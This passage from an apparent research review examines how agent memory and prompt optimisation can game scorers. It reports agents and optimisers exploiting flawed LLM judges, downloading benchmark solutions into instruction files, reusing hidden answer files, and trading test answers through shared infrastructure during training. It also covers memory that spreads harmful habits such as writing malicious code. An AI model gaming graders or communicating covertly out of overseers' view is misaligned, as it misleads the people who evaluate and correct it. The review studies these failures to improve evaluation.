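Piao and colleagues also propose a method that stores only a guide on how to write skills. For each task, the model uses the guide to write a new skill and discards that skill afterwards, much as JitMem writes a briefing only once it has the task. This method had the best test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. But it could also check its own output and retry once, which the other methods could not, so the guide may explain only part of the gain.

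### Exploiting the scorer

An exploit raises the score on new tasks as well as practised ones, because it works on the scorer. Pan and colleagues described an early form of this in 2024, which they called *in-context reward hacking*. A model with fixed weights acts, reads the results and adjusts its behaviour, and this loop can increase both its objective and harmful side effects. In one of their examples, an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter retrieves its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

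Similar behaviour has since appeared in prompts that developers keep. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of automatic prompt optimisation for contract review and code assessment. In one loop, a language-model judge compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain stock terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that the agent put them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. This is a clear example of the *Goodhart effect*, in which optimising a measure weakens its link to the goal.

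In another of Wahi's loops, an import error had labelled as compliant a contract that lacked its required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt so that the agent would agree with the label. These cases come from single runs on small sets of tests, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, produced such exploits on purpose. They ran GEPA with faulty rewards in three settings and separately measured a true reward that the optimiser never saw:

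- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the faulty reward required that answer.
- Simulated users asked about delusional ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI and giving the others a sensible reply.
- The model had to build a chain of words and criticise its own work. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

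Optimisation generally raised the faulty reward and the rate of hacking, and lowered the true reward. However, in most runs the optimiser was explicitly told to look for hacks, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often hacks would appear unprompted.

Which of a judge's flaws will an optimiser find first? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this in reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights and involves no memory. Some judges accept a lone "{" as the correct answer to a maths problem, but training can reinforce that trick only if the model sometimes tries it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two rates, both measured before training:

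exposure = responses per step × rate at which the model produces the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. If the model produces another pattern only 0.3% of the time, its exposure is 0.7 even when the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems. A GRPO group has few other successes on a hard problem, so an accepted exploit receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would on an easy one.

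The researchers had planted the patterns in the model's earlier fine-tuning, because the original model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Their result is strong evidence about which exploit comes first, but not about how often exploits arise naturally.

Searching over text may work differently. Wahi's loops ran for only about five rounds each, so they had little chance of finding an exploit by accident. But a capable model writes each edit after reading the agent's failures and the judge's verdicts, so it can find an exploit by reasoning. It is still unknown whether exposure predicts exploits in stored text.

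### How well do the remedies work?

**Held-out tasks** can reveal luck and overfitting, provided that the developer doesn't also use them to pick the winner. If the developer uses 50 held-out tasks to choose among 16 texts, the best score is inflated as calculated above. Small held-out sets are another problem. On Wahi's largest set of tests, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 practice cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out rise amounts to only two more passes, which is weak evidence for the general improvement Wahi infers from the similar rises. Most of the other sets had between four and eight held-out cases or none.

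The held-out tasks also have to resemble future work. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil et al., 2026) tested agents that carried memories and skills forward as they gained access to more tools, skills and specialist helpers. The benefit on held-out tasks was inconsistent from one stage to the next.

Held-out tasks don't reveal an exploit if the same scorer grades them. GEPA chooses its final prompt by its score on validation tasks that it did not use to write its edits, but Biddulph and Carroll's runs ended in hacking because the faulty reward was used to grade those tasks too.

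A new judge can catch an exploit if it doesn't share the old judge's flaw. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the judge xVerify almost never accepted any of the 14 patterns, and no run against it ended in an exploit. A much larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge resists exploits. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

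Repairing a judge does not reliably prevent further exploitation. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had. Patches for known flaws, such as Hy-Memory's traps against storing everything, may leave other flaws open. Tuning can also overfit the judge. Wahi tuned one on 15 code directories until it matched the reference scores 80% of the time, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. None of these studies optimised the same memory text with a fixed judge and with a changing one, so it is unknown how much changing the judge helps.

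**Length limits** have the weakest support. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with limits of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens (78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%), although a tighter limit should leave less room for details of particular tasks. An exploit may also need only a sentence. Biddulph and Carroll cut their optimised prompts substantially, often without losing reward, and the shorter prompts still contained the hacking instructions.

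Shortening can also destroy useful text. In one AppWorld run that Zhang and colleagues describe, a single rewrite by Dynamic Cheatsheet cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

**Fewer selection rounds** reduce the effect of luck, as the calculation for four texts shows, and leave less time to find an exploit. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploits took hold only after the judge had rewarded the pattern 234 to 804 times. However, over 20 rounds of SkillOpt and EvoSkill, Piao and colleagues found that test scores rose along with practice scores on bug fixing and medical questions, but lagged far behind them on spreadsheets. A fixed limit on rounds would give up real gains on the first two tasks to avoid wasted effort on the third.

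### Reading the text

People can read an edit to a memory bank, unlike a change to the weights. Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts which caused frequent hacking usually described the hack in plain words. A monitor caught the hacking more reliably by reading those prompts than by reading the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning on the same rewards. When they told another model which hack to remove and it deleted the relevant lines, hacking fell and the true reward rose. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for would have a harder job.

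Judging whether an edit will help is harder than spotting a stated hack. Piao and colleagues had a language model grade finished skills without seeing any results, and its ranking agreed with the test scores in 108 of 126 pairs. The model's predictions for single edits had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the change in test score on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical tasks, so a developer still has to test an edit to find out what it does.

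A fault may also be missing from the text because the model already has it. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own work regardless of the prompt, so the optimised prompts did not have to discourage criticism.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that people can read a stored prompt and still fail to foresee what a small change to it will do. In an extreme example, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would lower a model's score on competition maths without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the usual instructions, but no bad advice that a reviewer could have spotted. GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76% to 10% because the model ended most of its responses with placeholder text from the instructions instead of an answer.

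## Can notes make later tasks easier to score without making them easier to do?

When adding a note to an agent's memory raises the score, the agent may be doing better work, or work of the same quality may be passing more often. To tell these apart, a developer can collect work from later episodes, some with the note and some without, and have both the training scorer and an independent grader mark all of it. The independent grader is one that training has never optimised against and that the note can't influence except by improving the work.

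Suppose the success rates are:

| Grader | Without the note | With the note | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scorer | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Independent grader | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The note's counterfactual value is 0.30 by the training scorer but 0.05 by the independent grader. The other 0.25, five-sixths of the apparent gain, appears only under the training scorer. Out of 100 attempts with the note, at least 25 pass the training scorer but fail the independent grader. Reading a few of those is probably the quickest way to find out what the note does.

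Detecting an inflated score takes far fewer attempts than confirming a real benefit. Suppose the graders agree on every attempt without the note, and the independent grader never passes work that the training scorer fails. The expected gap of 0.25 then reaches twice its standard error after about 12 attempts with the note and 12 without. The independent gain of 0.05 needs about 800 of each. A developer may therefore learn early that most of the gain is spurious and still not know whether the note helps at all.

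Both graders should mark the same saved work. Otherwise, they will disagree partly because the answers differ. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which an agent repeatedly revises how a memory works, including MemPro, whose agent rewrites its own memory program. Regrading MemPro's saved answers changed 0.4% of the verdicts, but generating new answers from the same memory changed 7.5%.

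Fang and colleagues also tried a second judge on one of MemPro's selected versions. That version gained 2.74 percentage points on held-out questions under the original judge, but lost 0.15 points when the second judge scored the same answers. A gain of this size can therefore depend entirely on the choice of judge. The comparison doesn't show which judge was right, or that the memory had adapted to the first judge's preferences.

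A developer can also run the test by deleting text. Deleting the hacking instructions from Biddulph and Carroll's optimised prompts lowered the faulty reward and raised the true one, so those instructions had raised the work's score while making the work worse. Part of their true reward for the word-chain task came from a judge that saw the solution without any commentary, so the model's remarks about its own work could not affect that judge's score. They also compared the judges that detected hacking with two people who each labelled 120 cases. The judges agreed with the people on 88% of labels, and the people agreed with each other on 93%.

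### When the second grader misleads

An independent grader has to be closer to the real goal than the training scorer is. Many memory benchmarks use token F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. *REMem* (2026) compared token F1 and a language-model judge with human grading on 100 answers to LoCoMo's questions about long conversations. The correlation with the human verdicts was 0.55 for token F1 and 0.83 for the judge. The judge disagreed with the human on seven answers, accepting five wrong ones and rejecting two correct paraphrases.

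The choice of grader can also change which memory looks better. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), the memory system SimpleMem scored more than twice as high as another, A-Mem, on token F1 (0.268 against 0.116), but a language-model judge gave SimpleMem a low score for meaning. A developer who used token F1 as the independent grader might dismiss a real improvement because the better answers used different words.

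The test fails in the opposite direction if both graders miss the same errors. The invoice script got the March total right but deleted three unpaid invoices. If both graders check only totals, both scores will rise from 0.50 to 0.80 despite the missing records. More runs won't fix this. *SkillRevise* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites a skill after a failed run, separates flaky tests from partial ones. Repetition can average out a flaky test's errors, but a partial test leaves out the same requirements every time. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, adding checks of a different kind and holding back when they disagree.

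A note can also contain the correct answer to the later task. If the agent copies it, both graders will pass the answer, as would any grader that sees only the finished work. To find out whether the agent can do the task itself, the developer has to change the task.

### Stored answers to recurring tasks

Memory is often meant for reusing answers. A user who asks the same question every Monday would like the agent to remember what it found, if the answer is still true. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in coding agents, includes tasks that depend on a random string from an earlier session. An agent that doesn't have the string in memory can only guess, so these tasks are meant to be solved by recall.

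Recall is a problem when the score is meant to measure or train an ability, because the agent scores well on tasks it has seen without improving on others. A bonus like SAGE's depends on whether a later task passes with a stored skill, and it has no term to distinguish a general function from a stored answer.

Of the several observed cases, the closest to agent-written memory is the self-written skill in *SkillsBench* that worked as an answer key for a web-page task. To keep such material out of the human-curated skills, Li and colleagues also ban constants taken from the task and exact sequences of commands that solve it, and an automated agent checks each submission. They do this because the comparison between agents with and without skills is meant to measure the value of a reusable procedure, and a skill containing the answer path would spoil it.

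Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, an undated statement from the team behind a benchmark of command-line tasks, describes a coding agent called ForgeCode that starts by writing an AGENTS.md file, which coding agents check for instructions. In several attempts, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team changed the scores of those attempts to zero. The agent wrote the file at the start of the attempt that used it, so the statement doesn't show an answer passing from one episode to the next. For that to happen, the file would only have had to stay in place for the next attempt.

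Earlier attempts can leak answers too. *Glasseek* (2026), a guide to training and evaluating agents that do long web searches, presents transcripts of five forms of answer leakage, including reading previous agents' solution traces. It says that looking up such material may be fine in everyday use, but not in evaluation. It proposes blocking certain websites and restricting which files an agent can open.

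A note that records where to find an answer can raise later scores even if it doesn't contain the answer itself. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with everything from earlier games still in context. Each game counts as an episode because it had its own result. A file in a hidden location held the solution, and the software recorded every time a model opened it. Models often played several games before finding the file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

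Stolen and deduced answers look the same in finished work, but this experiment can distinguish them by using the file log. It is weaker evidence about the effect of memory. Some models and runs may have been more likely to cheat, which would also make one use of the file a good predictor of the next. Roth and colleagues also kept the whole record of play, whereas a model that had to choose what to write down might have left the file out.

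Removing answers from memory may do little harm. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software and learns from its earlier tasks. Liu, Tong and colleagues worried that a test task might resemble a practice task so closely that the agent could copy the old solution. They say others had observed this problem with a memory system called EvolveMem. Their agent therefore receives only the names of the functions that worked before, without their order or settings, and the software removes identifying details from task descriptions before searching memory.

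With these limits, the agent passed 88.0% of validation tasks. It passed 83.3% when Liu and colleagues gave it the full sequence of function calls instead, and 81.7% when they left the identifying details in. The size of these drops is uncertain because there were only 20 validation tasks, but their direction suggests that the agent wasn't gaining much from copied solutions. If it had been, the fuller memory should have raised the score.

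Copied answers are a greater risk in SkillRevise, because it revises a skill and measures its success on the same task. With up to three revisions, GPT-5.5 passed 61.6% of *SkillsBench* tasks, compared with 36.0% without a skill. The system may use anything it observes during a repair, but the paper restricts what a finished skill may keep. For example, a skill may tell the agent to find the output path in the task instructions but may not include the path itself. Human reviewers found no direct answers in a sample of finished skills. The system's own log lists hard-coded details as the main problem in 2 of 122 revisions and as a contributing problem in 10, though 26 revisions had no recorded problem type. Copied answers therefore seem to explain little of the gain, but part of it must come from having several tries at each task.

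### Facts about how the work is checked

An agent that knows the acceptance criteria can do better work. Notes such as "The client's system rejects dates in any other format" and "run the accessibility tests before you finish" are about how work is checked, and any competent employee would pass them on. SkillRevise sensibly lets a skill retain the required format, the permitted error and the instruction to rerun a check, but not hidden test values or guesses about what the grader overlooks. The allowed information describes what the user wants, while the excluded information is useful only because the scorer measures that imperfectly.

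Whether a fact makes a task easier to do or only easier to score can depend on the user. By token F1, "Sweden" scores 1.00 when the reference answer is "Sweden", but "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) kept the model the same and changed only the answering prompt. On LoCoMo, the average token F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another, and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to wordiness.

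A single line in a memory file, "answer in as few words as possible", could have the same effect. This is a useful preference to record if the user wants short answers. Otherwise, it can raise token F1 by up to 34 points without raising the score from a grader that checks only whether the fact is right. In a comparison of memory systems, a note like this could easily affect scores more than differences in what the systems remember.

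Researchers have observed stored text of this kind, including the judge's favourite terms in Wahi's optimised prompt and the list of inspected page elements in the *SkillsBench* answer key. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that agents with a growing memory tend to reuse rules of thumb that were associated with high success or satisfied users, even when those rules don't serve the real goal. But none of these studies trained a memory writer with cross-episode credit and then measured how many of its notes described the grader, so we can only infer how strongly that training favours such notes.

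### A lowered definition of done

Suppose an agent is building a website with ten features over many sessions, and in one session it writes a note to count a feature as done when its page loads. In later sessions, it ticks off all ten. If the scorer reads the checklist, the project gets ten out of ten, but an independent grader who tries each feature might find that six work.

A note can legitimately change the definition of done if the task's owner has changed it. For example, a customer may decide that a rough prototype is enough, and recording that decision saves later sessions from wasted effort. The note should include who made the decision, since a later reader has no other way to tell a change of plan from a shortcut.

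The first half of this failure, a false record of success, is easy to produce. Liu and colleagues ran their memory writer twice over the records of 24 failed tasks. The writer normally uses the evaluator's verdict and ignores the agent's own opinion of how the task went. When they turned that rule off, 12 of the 24 failures produced at least one memory entry falsely labelled "verified", because the agent's own tests had passed and the writer relied on them.

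Liu and colleagues counted entries but did not test how the false ones affected later tasks. False entries don't necessarily raise the score. In the survey by Li, Luo and colleagues, the agent that stored its mostly false verdicts as facts scored lower than other runs, presumably because the final scorer didn't rely on its records. A lowered standard raises the score only when the scorer uses the agent's own checklist, summary or tests. None of these studies found an agent raising its later scores this way, so the full effect remains a prediction.

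### Records that set an easy baseline

Some tasks reward improvement over an earlier result. Suppose an agent has to speed up a software build that takes 25 minutes, but the memory bank records that it takes 40. If the agent gets the build down to 24 minutes, a scorer that uses the recorded time as its baseline credits it with saving 16 minutes, when it saved one. The note raises the score without making the build easier to speed up. An independent grader would time the old and new versions on the same machine.

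Lowering a baseline is sometimes correct, for instance after a move to slower hardware. A developer can also create a misleading baseline unintentionally, by comparing each new version with a single noisy score for the old one. Fang and colleagues re-evaluated unchanged systems to measure how much their scores varied by chance. Depending on the method, 50–96% of the revisions the systems had accepted changed the score by less than two standard deviations of that noise. In unmodified MemPro and two variants, 52–71% of the questions that a revision seemed to fix were ones the old version could also answer on some tries.

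Their remedy is to evaluate both versions twice. A question counts as fixed only if the old version failed it both times and the new version passed it both times, and the system keeps a revision only if it fixes more questions than it breaks. Combined with better feedback and a chance to repair each revision, this rule made the gains on held-out questions much more consistent from run to run, though the average gain was not clearly larger.

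A baseline can also drift. The chip-design agent accepts a new version of its memory if its validation score is no more than five points below the previous round's. A memory that lost four points in every round would pass each time and be 20 points worse after five rounds. This didn't happen in practice. The third round scored eight points below the second, so the system discarded it. Comparing each round with the best so far would prevent this drift.

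There is no known case of an agent recording a low baseline and a later agent getting a higher reward because of it. Skill1 gives a higher reward for succeeding where the library has been weak, but its software calculates the baseline from task outcomes, so the agent can't write in a lower one.

### Notes that passed between OpenAI's training runs

The most direct evidence from training at a leading developer comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training, including that of an internal research model. In rare cases, agents had left notes in infrastructure shared with other runs, often as external memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents found these notes, and some inferred that they weren't alone and could use the same service to collaborate. This happened even when OpenAI hadn't enabled its official collaboration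 tool, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

OpenAI illustrates what it saw with a made-up message in which one agent offers the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. This would be the plainest kind of stored answer, passed between agents whose tasks OpenAI had meant to be independent.

OpenAI also estimated that, over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

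These findings show that text can connect separately scored runs even when nobody has given the agents a lasting memory. An agent need not intend this, because a note it leaves for itself works just as well for another agent. Crediting each agent only for its own episode is enough to reinforce reading useful notes, and it can also reinforce asking for help if a reply arrives before the episode ends.

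It is harder to explain why training would reinforce leaving answers for others. An agent that offers one answer in exchange for another may benefit within its own episode. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a carry-over from training with the official tool, where helping other agents is beneficial. The same weights control reading and writing, so a model that learns to look for notes might also become more likely to leave them. OpenAI's account doesn't separate these explanations.

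It also doesn't report how much the notes raised scores, or describe a matching training run in which agents couldn't leave notes, so nobody can apply the two-grader test to this case. The review relied on the models' written reasoning, so it may have missed notes that they left or used without mentioning them.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to sanctioned memory. In a memory directory like Claude Code's, the developer asks the agent to write, knows where the text is and can read all of it, which should make shared answers easier to find. But an agent still scores better if it reads a useful answer there, and when writing is allowed, the developer can no longer treat the writing itself as a warning sign, which would otherwise be the most obvious one. OpenAI counted only unauthorised communication, so its figures would not include an answer stored in a permitted file.

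## How do errors and habits become entrenched in memory?

A stored answer or shortcut lasts because it scores well. A memory entry can also last without scoring especially well, because it affects the evidence the agent later uses to judge it. The agent retrieves the entry, acts on it and stores the result, which then counts as further support for the entry.

Suppose an agent has two ways of doing a recurring task. Method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B 80%, but the agent happens to try A first, succeeds, and writes it down. From then on it retrieves the note and uses A every time. After 100 tasks, the memory bank holds about 60 successes with A and nothing about B. Every entry is accurate, but the agent has had about 20 fewer successes than it would have had with B. A forgetting rule based on success ratios, such as Simsek's Memory Worth, would probably keep A, because 0.60 is fairly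 high and the bank has no record of B to compare it with.

A bad first experience can have the same effect. If the agent's first try of B fails, which happens with probability 0.20, the agent may write "B doesn't work" and never try it again. Following this warning keeps the agent from discovering that it is false, whereas a false recommendation gets tested whenever the agent follows it. Waiting for two failures before writing the warning would cut the risk to 4% if the failures were independent, but often they aren't. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent runs into repeated timeouts from an online service, stores the conclusion that the service failed, and avoids it in later sessions. The timeouts may all have come from one brief outage, but the agent never finds out because it has stopped using the service.

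### How errors spread through retrieved examples

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents follow the examples they retrieve from memory. They tested three agents: one answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each finished task could enter the memory bank as an example for later tasks. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same tendency.

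Whether this helps depends on what the bank contains. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right under four storage rules:

| Storage rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

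Storing every attempt was worse than storing none, clearly so for the first two agents. To test whether copied mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The corrected examples gave better results from the start. Under the second and third rules, their advantage kept growing as the agent copied flawed outputs and stored the copies. Under the strictest rule, the advantage shrank and disappeared after about 2,000 tasks.

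Deleting old memory records helped only when the system could judge them well. One rule removed a record once the agent had retrieved it several times and the average result of those tasks was poor. When results were scored against correct answers, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model scored the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the system sometimes deleted good examples. A deployed agent rarely has the correct answers, so the gains measured with them are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

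Neither kind of filter would get the first agent to stop using method A. Its stored successes are real, so even a perfect judge would accept them.

A few early answers can determine whether a memory store ends up mostly false. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with ten records about a figure for an invented company, nine of them wrong by one digit. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight records drawn at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. The researchers never removed records or trained the model. In 173 of 220 runs, the store ended up mostly false, and very few ended with a fairly even mixture of true and false records.

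A small difference early in a run can lead to a very different memory store. In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight records were false. The run that began with a correct answer ended with 11 wrong records out of 160, while the run that began with a wrong answer ended with 159. Stores that began half false went wrong even more often, so errors can take over without a mostly false start. Larger models were also affected, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a false store in all 20 of its runs.

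Models can repeat a false record even when they already know the answer. In a version with real facts, where the false records named the wrong capital city, models shown only false records repeated the error 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. These rates, like the others, depend on records being retrieved at random. Ranking records by similarity changed the share of false endings by as much as 50 percentage points.

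Deleting a false entry may not end its influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a process they call error reproduction, in which a mistaken rule shapes an attempt, the agent stores the attempt, and a later summary of that attempt produces the rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't delete the stored attempts it shaped, so a later summary can still bring the rule back.

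Wang and colleagues built a system that stores raw trajectories, writes guidance for each new task, and then discards it. They compared it with a variant that kept the guidance for later tasks. Discarding the guidance raised success on held-out household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7% with Llama 4 Scout, and from 92.7% to 96.0% with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next. On online shopping, the gains were 12.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. Reproduced errors would explain these gains, but so would guidance that fitted later tasks badly. Both versions keep the trajectories, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from errors that return after deletion.

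A memory bank can also become less useful as it grows. According to *Hippo* (2026), an agent that kept accumulating experience without consolidating it improved at first, then declined until it performed worse than the same agent with no memory.

### Habits copied from highly rated cases

A habit that goes against the user's interests can still spread through memory if something in the record marks it as a success. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

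In the first, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of ordinary software repairs three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then gave the model requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. By the benchmark's measure, the share of requests that yielded working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same in both conditions.

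The experiment doesn't show which part of the memory caused this. The strategies may have encouraged the model to complete whatever it was asked to do, or several pages about coding may have made a harmful request look like routine work. A third condition with unrelated coding notes of the same length would help separate these explanations.

The second test examined habits more directly. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, earlier patients had responded well to reassurance and breathing exercises. The new patient had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The seven models tested took the harmful or unwanted action in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the memories. GPT-5 had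 the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

Because the researchers wrote those histories, the result shows that models copy such habits but leaves open whether they would acquire them. A smaller experiment tracked a customer-service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, as it acquired a habit over 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to offer refunds that customers hadn't asked for. Ten requests per check are too few to measure the exact size of the change, but the logs make this explanation fairly convincing.

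In the case of method A, the agent was stuck with a habit that lowered its score. Needless refunds, however, probably do raise ratings, so trying alternatives would only confirm that refunds "work".

### False notes in game-playing agents

The best-known public case comes from *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played an old Pokémon game. Later remakes require the player to bring tea to a thirsty guard, but the original has no such item. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, the model repeatedly treated the tea as necessary and spent many hours looking for it. The report also describes a more severe form, context poisoning, in which false claims enter the agent's goals and its summary of the game. Because the agent keeps rereading both, the claims can take a very long time to remove. The mistaken idea about the tea presumably came from the model's knowledge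 of the remakes, and its own notes then preserved it. All of this happened within one long game, so it is memory within an episode under the definition used here.

In a newer experiment, agents carried false notes into separately scored tasks. For *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, on simulated islands for 30 hours without a task. The agents' context and the island reset every hour, but their memory files survived. Afterwards, these agents and others with no experience of the island had an hour for each of several scored tasks.

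Experience generally helped. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But when the task was to build the tallest tower, two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer. One of the weakest builders had written, incorrectly, that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them into position. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief and ran the task five more times, the agent built significantly taller towers.

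Another agent's files held a real counterpart to method A, a note recording its discovery that it could throw a block much higher by jumping first. The note was true and useful for one task. Without it, the agent's time to land a block on the high point rose from one minute to 19. But removing the note also improved the agent's score for moving as many objects there as possible, apparently because the agent went back to carrying and placing them, a more reliable method that the note had crowded out.

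An agent can also fail to notice that its observations contradict its memory. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose running notes said that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The claim survived several updates even though the agent kept observing that the pot was empty. A mistake about the agent's location was corrected and then came back. The claim about the pot eventually dropped out of the notes, but the agent didn't record that the pot was empty.

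Sometimes the lesson an agent stores after a mistake leads it to repeat the mistake. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a travel agent that tries to pay for a booking change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. After the system rejects the payment, the agent wrongly attributes the rejection to the order of its steps and stores advice to rearrange them and try again. The paper's remedy is to have other models write the lesson and to store it only if every reviewer agrees.

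An agent can keep repeating a false note without that note being the cause of its failures. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of a GPT-3.5 agent that wrote a reflection after each failed attempt at a household task. In one task it had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The paper identified 16 tasks with repeated reflections like these and reran them with the memory wiped before every attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, where it had previously needed seven and eight. It still hadn't solved the other 14 after ten attempts each, so for most of these tasks the model probably couldn't do the task even without the false notes.

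### What training adds

In all these cases the model's weights stayed fixed, so changing the memory text could change the behaviour. Training can move an entrenched habit into the weights if the habit raises the score, or weaken it if it doesn't.

In the method A example, suppose an agent with the note still tries B in 1% of its attempts. In a GRPO group of 16 attempts, the chance that at least one uses B is only 15%. When one does, it tends to beat the group's average, so training slowly favours B. Imitating successful transcripts also favours B slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of using B by 0.80/0.60, or 4/3, so with plenty of data it takes about 16 rounds for B to go from 1% to half of all attempts. In a batch of only 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that B doesn't appear at all, and imitating that batch would make the agent even less likely to try it. If the note stops the agent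 from ever trying B, the agent can't learn from either kind of training that B is better.

Suppose that a needless refund raises the chance of a top rating from 0.60 to 0.90. Imitating the top-rated conversations would then multiply the model's odds of giving such a refund by 1.5 each round, and a note recommending refunds would make those odds higher to begin with. If the trainer leaves the memory bank out of the prompt, the model learns to give refunds without the note, and deleting the note no longer stops them.

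*ANCHOR* studies models that train on coding and mathematics problems they set for themselves, with no growing memory bank. It measured how often each model resisted copying a harmful habit from histories like those Shao and colleagues wrote, both before and after this training. Resistance fell in five of six models. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 61.0% to 34.1% after training with a method called R-Zero. So training a model's weights can make it more likely to follow bad precedents, even when the training has nothing to do with them.

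The paper is named after its remedy, a supervising language model that reviews the proposed problems, the reasoning, the answers and the results. The supervisor points out faults without supplying solutions, and a summary of its comments goes into the prompt for later training steps. With this supervision, Qwen3-8B's resistance ended at 73.2%, compared with 43.9% with a fixed set of written rules. The smaller Qwen3-4B recovered to 53.7%, just short of where it began. However, the supervisor was instructed to look for unnecessary freebies offered to satisfy past preferences, which is very close to what the test measures, so its success may not extend to habits that its instructions don't list.

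Entrenchment without training is well documented, but none of these studies trained a model while it was writing its own memory and then checked whether a habit persisted after the note was gone. It is therefore a reasonable prediction, based on how training assigns credit, that training would reinforce an entrenched note.

### Which remedies break the loop?

**Expiry dates** work best for notes that nobody uses. Lam and colleagues propose giving each memory a relevance of

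exp(−(t/η)^κ)

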